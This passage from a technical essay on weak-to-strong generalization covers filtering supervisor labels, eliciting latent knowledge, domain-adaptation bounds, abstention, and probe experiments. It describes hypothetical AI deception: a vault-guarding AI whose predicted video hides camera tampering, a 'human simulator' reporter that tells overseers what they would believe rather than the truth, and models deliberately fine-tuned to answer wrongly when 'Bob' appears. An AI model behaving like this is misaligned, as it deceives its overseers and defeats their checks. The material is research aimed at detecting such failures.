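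A perfect filter prevents this loss, but the student keeps whatever preference it already had. The numbers are only a rough guide, because neural network training does not calculate such probabilities explicitly. Still, they show why the student's behavior on hard problems depends so much on what it learned before it saw any labels.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks good. The AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict that video correctly. Developers therefore want to train an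 extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious way to train the reporter resembles filtering by reliability. People cannot follow complicated plans, so developers let a weak AI run the vault and train the reporter only on scenes that people fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts the system's own picture of the vault into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
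- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on scenes that people understand. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there and people cannot detect the tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favors the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. They do not consider it obvious which reporter training would find even if the data contained no mistakes.

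Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works in the worst case, so a single possible failure counts against a strategy, however unlikely it is. The human simulator therefore shows that training on reliably answered questions comes with no guarantee, but not that students usually become simulators. They find it plausible that translation is the most natural way to answer, since the system has already worked out what is happening in the scene.

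### Does pretraining favor the truth?

Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why language models generalize well from easy questions. Fine-tuning may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which should be the same for easy and hard questions. A few easy labels would then be enough, because the model would only have to learn which existing representation to use.

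But pretraining also teaches a model which mistakes people commonly make, so human errors may be easy to copy, as Burns and colleagues warn. Which rule is easier to learn may also depend on how capable the student is. Translating the student's understanding into human terms is simple if it understands a problem much as a person does, but becomes more complicated if it uses concepts that people lack. Predicting what a person would say may not become more complicated in the same way.

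The type of supervisor matters too. If the supervisor is a small language model, the student has almost nothing from which to learn its errors, because a perfect filter removes them all from the training set and pretraining data contain little about how, for instance, Qwen3 0.6B goes wrong at chess. Human errors are common in pretraining data, so experiments with weak models may underestimate how often students would imitate human supervisors after filtering.

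### Two worlds with the same training data

The ambiguity extends beyond imitation. Suppose two worlds, A and B, have the same retained yes-or-no problems, the same correct labels on them, and the same mix of problems in use. Outside the retained region R, every true answer in world B is the opposite of the one in world A.

In each world, the labeling rule is the same in training and use, so the only shift is covariate shift. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the student gives the same answers in both. Each answer outside R is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the student's error rates on those problems add up to 100%. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong on at least half of them.

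If the retained set contains only the easy problems of the running example, 80% of the problems in use are outside R. No training method can then guarantee an error rate below 40%, even with unlimited retained labels and unlimited unlabeled problems from use. Guessing on every problem outside R would give an equally good guarantee.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider three assumptions: the labeling rule stays the same, the training problems resemble those met in use, and some available model does well on both. They prove that if either of the last two fails, no method is guaranteed to succeed without labels for problems met in use, even if the other two assumptions hold. Turning concept shift into covariate shift secures only the first assumption.

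World B is strange, however. If R is arithmetic with numbers below 100, sums in World B would work normally up to 100 and come out wrong above it. Guarantees become possible once we have reason to exclude such worlds.

### When a different mix of problems helps

One way to exclude them is to assume that the truth follows one of a restricted set of rules. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under such a restriction, training on a different mix of problems can even be better than training on the mix the student will meet in use.

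The main example is the parity function. The input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in some hidden subset. Suppose there are three numbers and the hidden subset is the first two. If each number is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single number is correlated with the answer, so the student has to consider combinations. Long lists have far too many combinations to try.

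Now suppose each number in the training data is +1 with probability 90%. The average product of a number and the answer is then 0.8 for the two numbers in the subset and 0.51 for the third, so the student can find the subset by looking at one number at a time. The rule it learns works on any mix of inputs. Medvedev and colleagues prove that an efficient method of this kind works for all parities, even with random errors in the labels.

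Easy problems might reveal a rule in a similar way, for example by showing separately the steps that hard problems combine. But the result requires the true rule to be a parity function, and in its setting every input has some chance of appearing in the training data. The training mix is also chosen to make learning easier, while a filter selects problems based on what the supervisor knows. If the student can represent the supervisor's rule, including its mistakes, as easily as the true rule, the easy problems still fit both.

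### Unlabeled problems with labeled neighbors

Another way to exclude strange worlds is to assume that similar problems tend to have the same answer. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, who had earlier tested the cut statistic, develop this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They prove that a student can be right on problems without labels if enough of those problems have correctly labeled neighbors.

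A problem's neighbors are similar problems, such as reworded versions of the same movie review. The argument applies only if the student is consistent, meaning that it gives neighbors the same answer. If a consistent student is wrong on an unlabeled problem, it is also wrong on that problem's neighbors, so it contradicts any correct labels they have. A student that fits the retained labels well cannot contradict them often.

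The theory treats each true answer separately. Among problems whose true answer is "yes", for example, let

- e be the share of retained labels that are wrong,
- d be the share of retained problems on which the student disagrees with the label, and
- r be the share of discarded problems on which the student is not consistent with its answers to their neighbors.

The expansion condition concerns every set U of discarded problems on which a student of this type could be consistently wrong. It requires that

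share of correctly labeled retained problems with a neighbor in U > c × share of discarded problems in U.

The constant c measures how well the discarded problems are connected to the retained ones. The condition can ignore any set that makes up no more than a small share q of the discarded problems. The coverage-expansion bound is then

error on discarded problems ≤ r + max(q, d / (c × (1 − e))).

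To see why, suppose the student is consistently wrong on a share u of the discarded problems, and u is greater than q. The neighbors of those problems include more than a share c × u of the correctly labeled retained problems, or more than c × u × (1 − e) of all retained problems. The student contradicts the label on each of these neighbors, so d is at least c × u × (1 − e). Therefore u is at most d / (c × (1 − e)), and adding r covers the problems on which the student is inconsistent.

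For example, suppose that 10% of the retained labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 8% of all the retained labels, and it is inconsistent on 5% of the discarded problems. If c is 0.5 and q is negligible, the bound is 5% + 8% / (0.5 × 0.9), or about 23%. If c is only 0.1, the bound rises to 94%, which is almost useless. If the discarded problems have no neighbors in the retained set, c is 0 and there is no bound.

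The main version of the theorem is tighter. It also assumes that the discarded problems the student gets right have enough neighbors with wrong labels. A consistent student has to contradict those labels, so part of its disagreement consists of corrections rather than mistakes. The bound becomes

error on discarded problems ≤ (1 + e / (1 − 2e)) × r + max(q, (d − c × e) / (c × (1 − 2e))),

provided that d + r is less than c × (1 − q − e). With c at 0.5, the numbers in the example now give about 13% instead of 23%.

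The theorem also shows when imitation is unlikely. A student that imitates the supervisor must switch from right to wrong answers where the supervisor's competence ends. If that limit separates similar problems, the imitator often gives neighbors different answers, so r is large. Training the student to be consistent therefore works against imitation. But the theorem covers only direct neighbors of the retained problems, so a gradual rise in difficulty is not enough for it to apply. An olympiad problem may have no neighbor among the problems a supervisor can solve.

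### A test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory with a crude supervisor, a rule that labels a movie review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. It leaves all other reviews unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier that used SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. The table gives the student's highest error rate in five training runs and the limit predicted by the theory.

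| True answer | Wrong labels | Student's error on labeled reviews | Predicted limit | Student's error on unlabeled reviews | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

The student did much better than guessing on the unlabeled reviews, although none of its training examples were of this kind. On the labeled reviews, it corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones.

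This success depended on the type of student. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every label but do no better than guessing on the remaining reviews. The SentenceBERT student could not fit the labels so closely. It disagreed with 12% of the labels on negative reviews and 29% of those on positive ones. Its representation made the supervisor's rule hard to copy, so it had to learn something more general.

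The unlabeled reviews lacked a keyword or contained both words equally often, which does not necessarily make them harder than the others, so the test provides little evidence about discarding hard problems. The predicted limits are also approximate, because the researchers used a heuristic search for the set U with the fewest neighbors, and the true value of c may be lower. Measuring c requires the true answers, which developers lack for the problems the supervisor cannot solve.

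### Declining unfamiliar problems

A student can also avoid mistakes on unfamiliar problems by not answering them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as PQ-learning, where P is the mix of problems in training and Q is the mix the student faces in use. The student receives labeled problems from P and unlabeled problems from Q, and may decline to answer. With enough data, it rarely answers a problem from Q wrongly and rarely declines one from P, no matter how different the two mixes are.

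The student can consider every available rule that fits the retained labels and answer only where all of them agree. If the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer must be right. In the running example, both the true rule and the supervisor's rule fit a perfectly filtered set. They disagree on about 41% of the problems in use, so the student declines those. This avoids every mistake an imitator would make, and developers don't need to know which rule is true.

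Abstention leaves unanswered the problems for which developers wanted a better student. The student may also decline many others, because a large neural network can represent rules that fit all the retained labels but disagree with each other almost everywhere else. The guarantee does not limit how often the student declines problems from Q. Abstention is more useful if developers can send the declined problems to a better source, or if they have good reasons to consider only a small set of rules.

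### What a test has to measure

High accuracy does not by itself show that a student has learned the truth. Suppose the supervisor gets 80 out of 100 medium problems right. A student that aims at the truth but often slips can have the same total as a perfect imitator:

| Student | Right where supervisor is right | Right where supervisor is wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the truth, with unrelated errors | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
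| Imitates the supervisor | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

To tell them apart, researchers need problems that the supervisor gets wrong and whose true answers they know. They can then measure how often the student answers correctly and how often it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor.

A student that is much more accurate than its supervisor cannot be purely imitating it. By this standard, the chess students that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on filtered labels were not pure imitators, since they solved several times as many test puzzles as their supervisor. But the filter had removed most of the supervisor's mistakes from their training data, and the students had little chance to learn these mistakes elsewhere.

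Such tests are harder to build for human supervisors. People write most answer keys, so a student that imitates the best human experts gets nearly full marks. Benchmarks with errors, such as FrontierMath, provide some exceptions. If experts first published a wrong answer and later corrected it, researchers could check which answer a student gives. But many of these errors are probably random slips, which even a good simulator of human experts would not reproduce.

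### Easy training questions and hard test questions

Hase and colleagues found that accuracy can stay high when training data contain only easy questions with true labels. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions from MMLU, trivia questions that require several facts, and grade-school math problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and how hard a question was for other models. Most of their results are for Llama 2 70B, which learned from 8 to 10 examples in its prompt or from 160 training examples.

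Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

All three accuracies are on hard questions. If the model scores 50% without training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the value is 80%. Unlike performance gap recovered (PGR), this measure uses the student's own accuracy before training as its baseline, so it does not count what the student could already do as a gain from easy labels.

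Training on easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. On the science questions and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning on the math problems was less successful. Trivially simple prompts in the same format gave different results, so the students learned more than the answer format.

Transfer weakened somewhat when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions in science, math and computing, training on 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

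Hase and colleagues also compared easy labels with noisier hard ones, which is close to a developer's choice of whether to filter. They assumed hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones and trained simple classifiers on Llama's activations. On the college questions, easy labels gave better results once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The difference is far greater in the running example, where 1.7% of the easy labels and 70% of the hard ones are wrong. Easy labels also gave better results more often than not when every label was correct but hard ones cost twice as much, so the same budget bought half as many.

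These results support discarding unreliable labels on hard problems, but they do not show whether the student learned to answer truthfully or to imitate human answers. The training labels were true, apart from errors the researchers simulated, and people knew the answers to all the test questions. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some test questions during pretraining. They caution that their findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

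### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) built a test that does separate the two. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob".

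In this test, only a probe that tracks the truth gets the right answer, not one that tracks what the model will say. The two probes give the same labels on the easy training questions, as they would on a perfectly filtered set. The probes usually tracked the truth, which suggests that a model can represent the right answer even when it gives a different one, and that easy questions can be enough to find this representation.

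However, the setup was favorable because the researchers had trained each model on both true and false answers, so representing them separately was useful. A name in the prompt also indicated which kind to give. Human mistakes come with no such signal, and a student may never have learned the right answer to a problem that nobody can solve.

### Features that stand out more than the truth

Besides the truth or the supervisor's rule, a student can learn any other feature that matches the retained labels, or a mixture of several features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, examined what happens when the test questions have a feature that stands out more to the model than truth does.

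For one method, they trained a probe on a simple dataset of labeled number comparisons. For each statement in the harder tests, they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it was true, appended "Yes" and "No" in turn, and scored the statement by the difference between the two sets of activations. They compared this probe with prompting and with unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search, which uses unlabeled hard questions to look for a direction in the activations along which "Yes" and "No" get confident, opposite scores.

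In one test, each math question had a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers modified one of them at random, so the change carried no information about which was correct:

- When the prompt said that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- When the solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy.
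- When it was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

Agreement with a person's opinion had the largest effect, which is worrying because a human simulator also reports what a person believes. In this case, though, the prompt stated the opinion, so the methods did not have to predict it.

Two other tests used features that were already in the data. Political statements had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the scores matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations. For a collection of online comments, the prompt asked whether each one was sexually explicit. The scores matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, for every method except one prompting method.

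A probe trained on number comparisons has no examples that teach it to ignore politics, because the comparisons have no political content. Likewise, if a misleading feature appears only in harder problems, training on the retained easy ones cannot teach the student to disregard it, even if their labels are perfect.

Canavan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of easy labels and unlabeled hard questions. They trained probes on both at once, and also averaged 128 or 256 unsupervised probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy comparisons. These methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. For instance, the ensembles that avoided the political feature did not avoid toxicity in the comments.

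Training on easy labels did clearly succeed at distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the unlabeled training examples were safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. It had an advantage because it did not use the unbalanced examples. With the 8B model, the probe's AUC was only 0.67.

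### Questions without a true answer

If students were less confident on problems they could not answer correctly, developers could at least discard the low-confidence answers. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing math solutions with political value statements, which have no objective truth value. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political statements in between.

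Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions, in a mixture with equal weight on each kind of statement. A value near 50% means a method is about as confident about politics as about math, while a method confident only about math would be near 100%. Every method that lacked true labels for these tasks scored below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the math solutions. They report that one prompting method failed by classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the unsupervised methods instead learned to tell math from politics.

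The researchers acknowledge that a mixture of school math and political values is artificial. They tested only prompts and probes, and only on models that answered without written reasoning. They did not fine-tune a student on the easy labels, so a student trained on a filtered set could do better. Still, a developer cannot assume that such a student will signal when a problem falls outside the region where its training labels were reliable.

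Accuracy on the retained problems would not reveal any of these failures. Canavan and colleagues warn that on tasks people cannot check, they may not notice that a method is inadequate until it causes serious harm. They recommend testing on data that include the expected difficulties and have known answers. For filtering, this would mean holding back some hard problems with checked labels, including ones the supervisor confidently gets wrong, and using them only to test the student.
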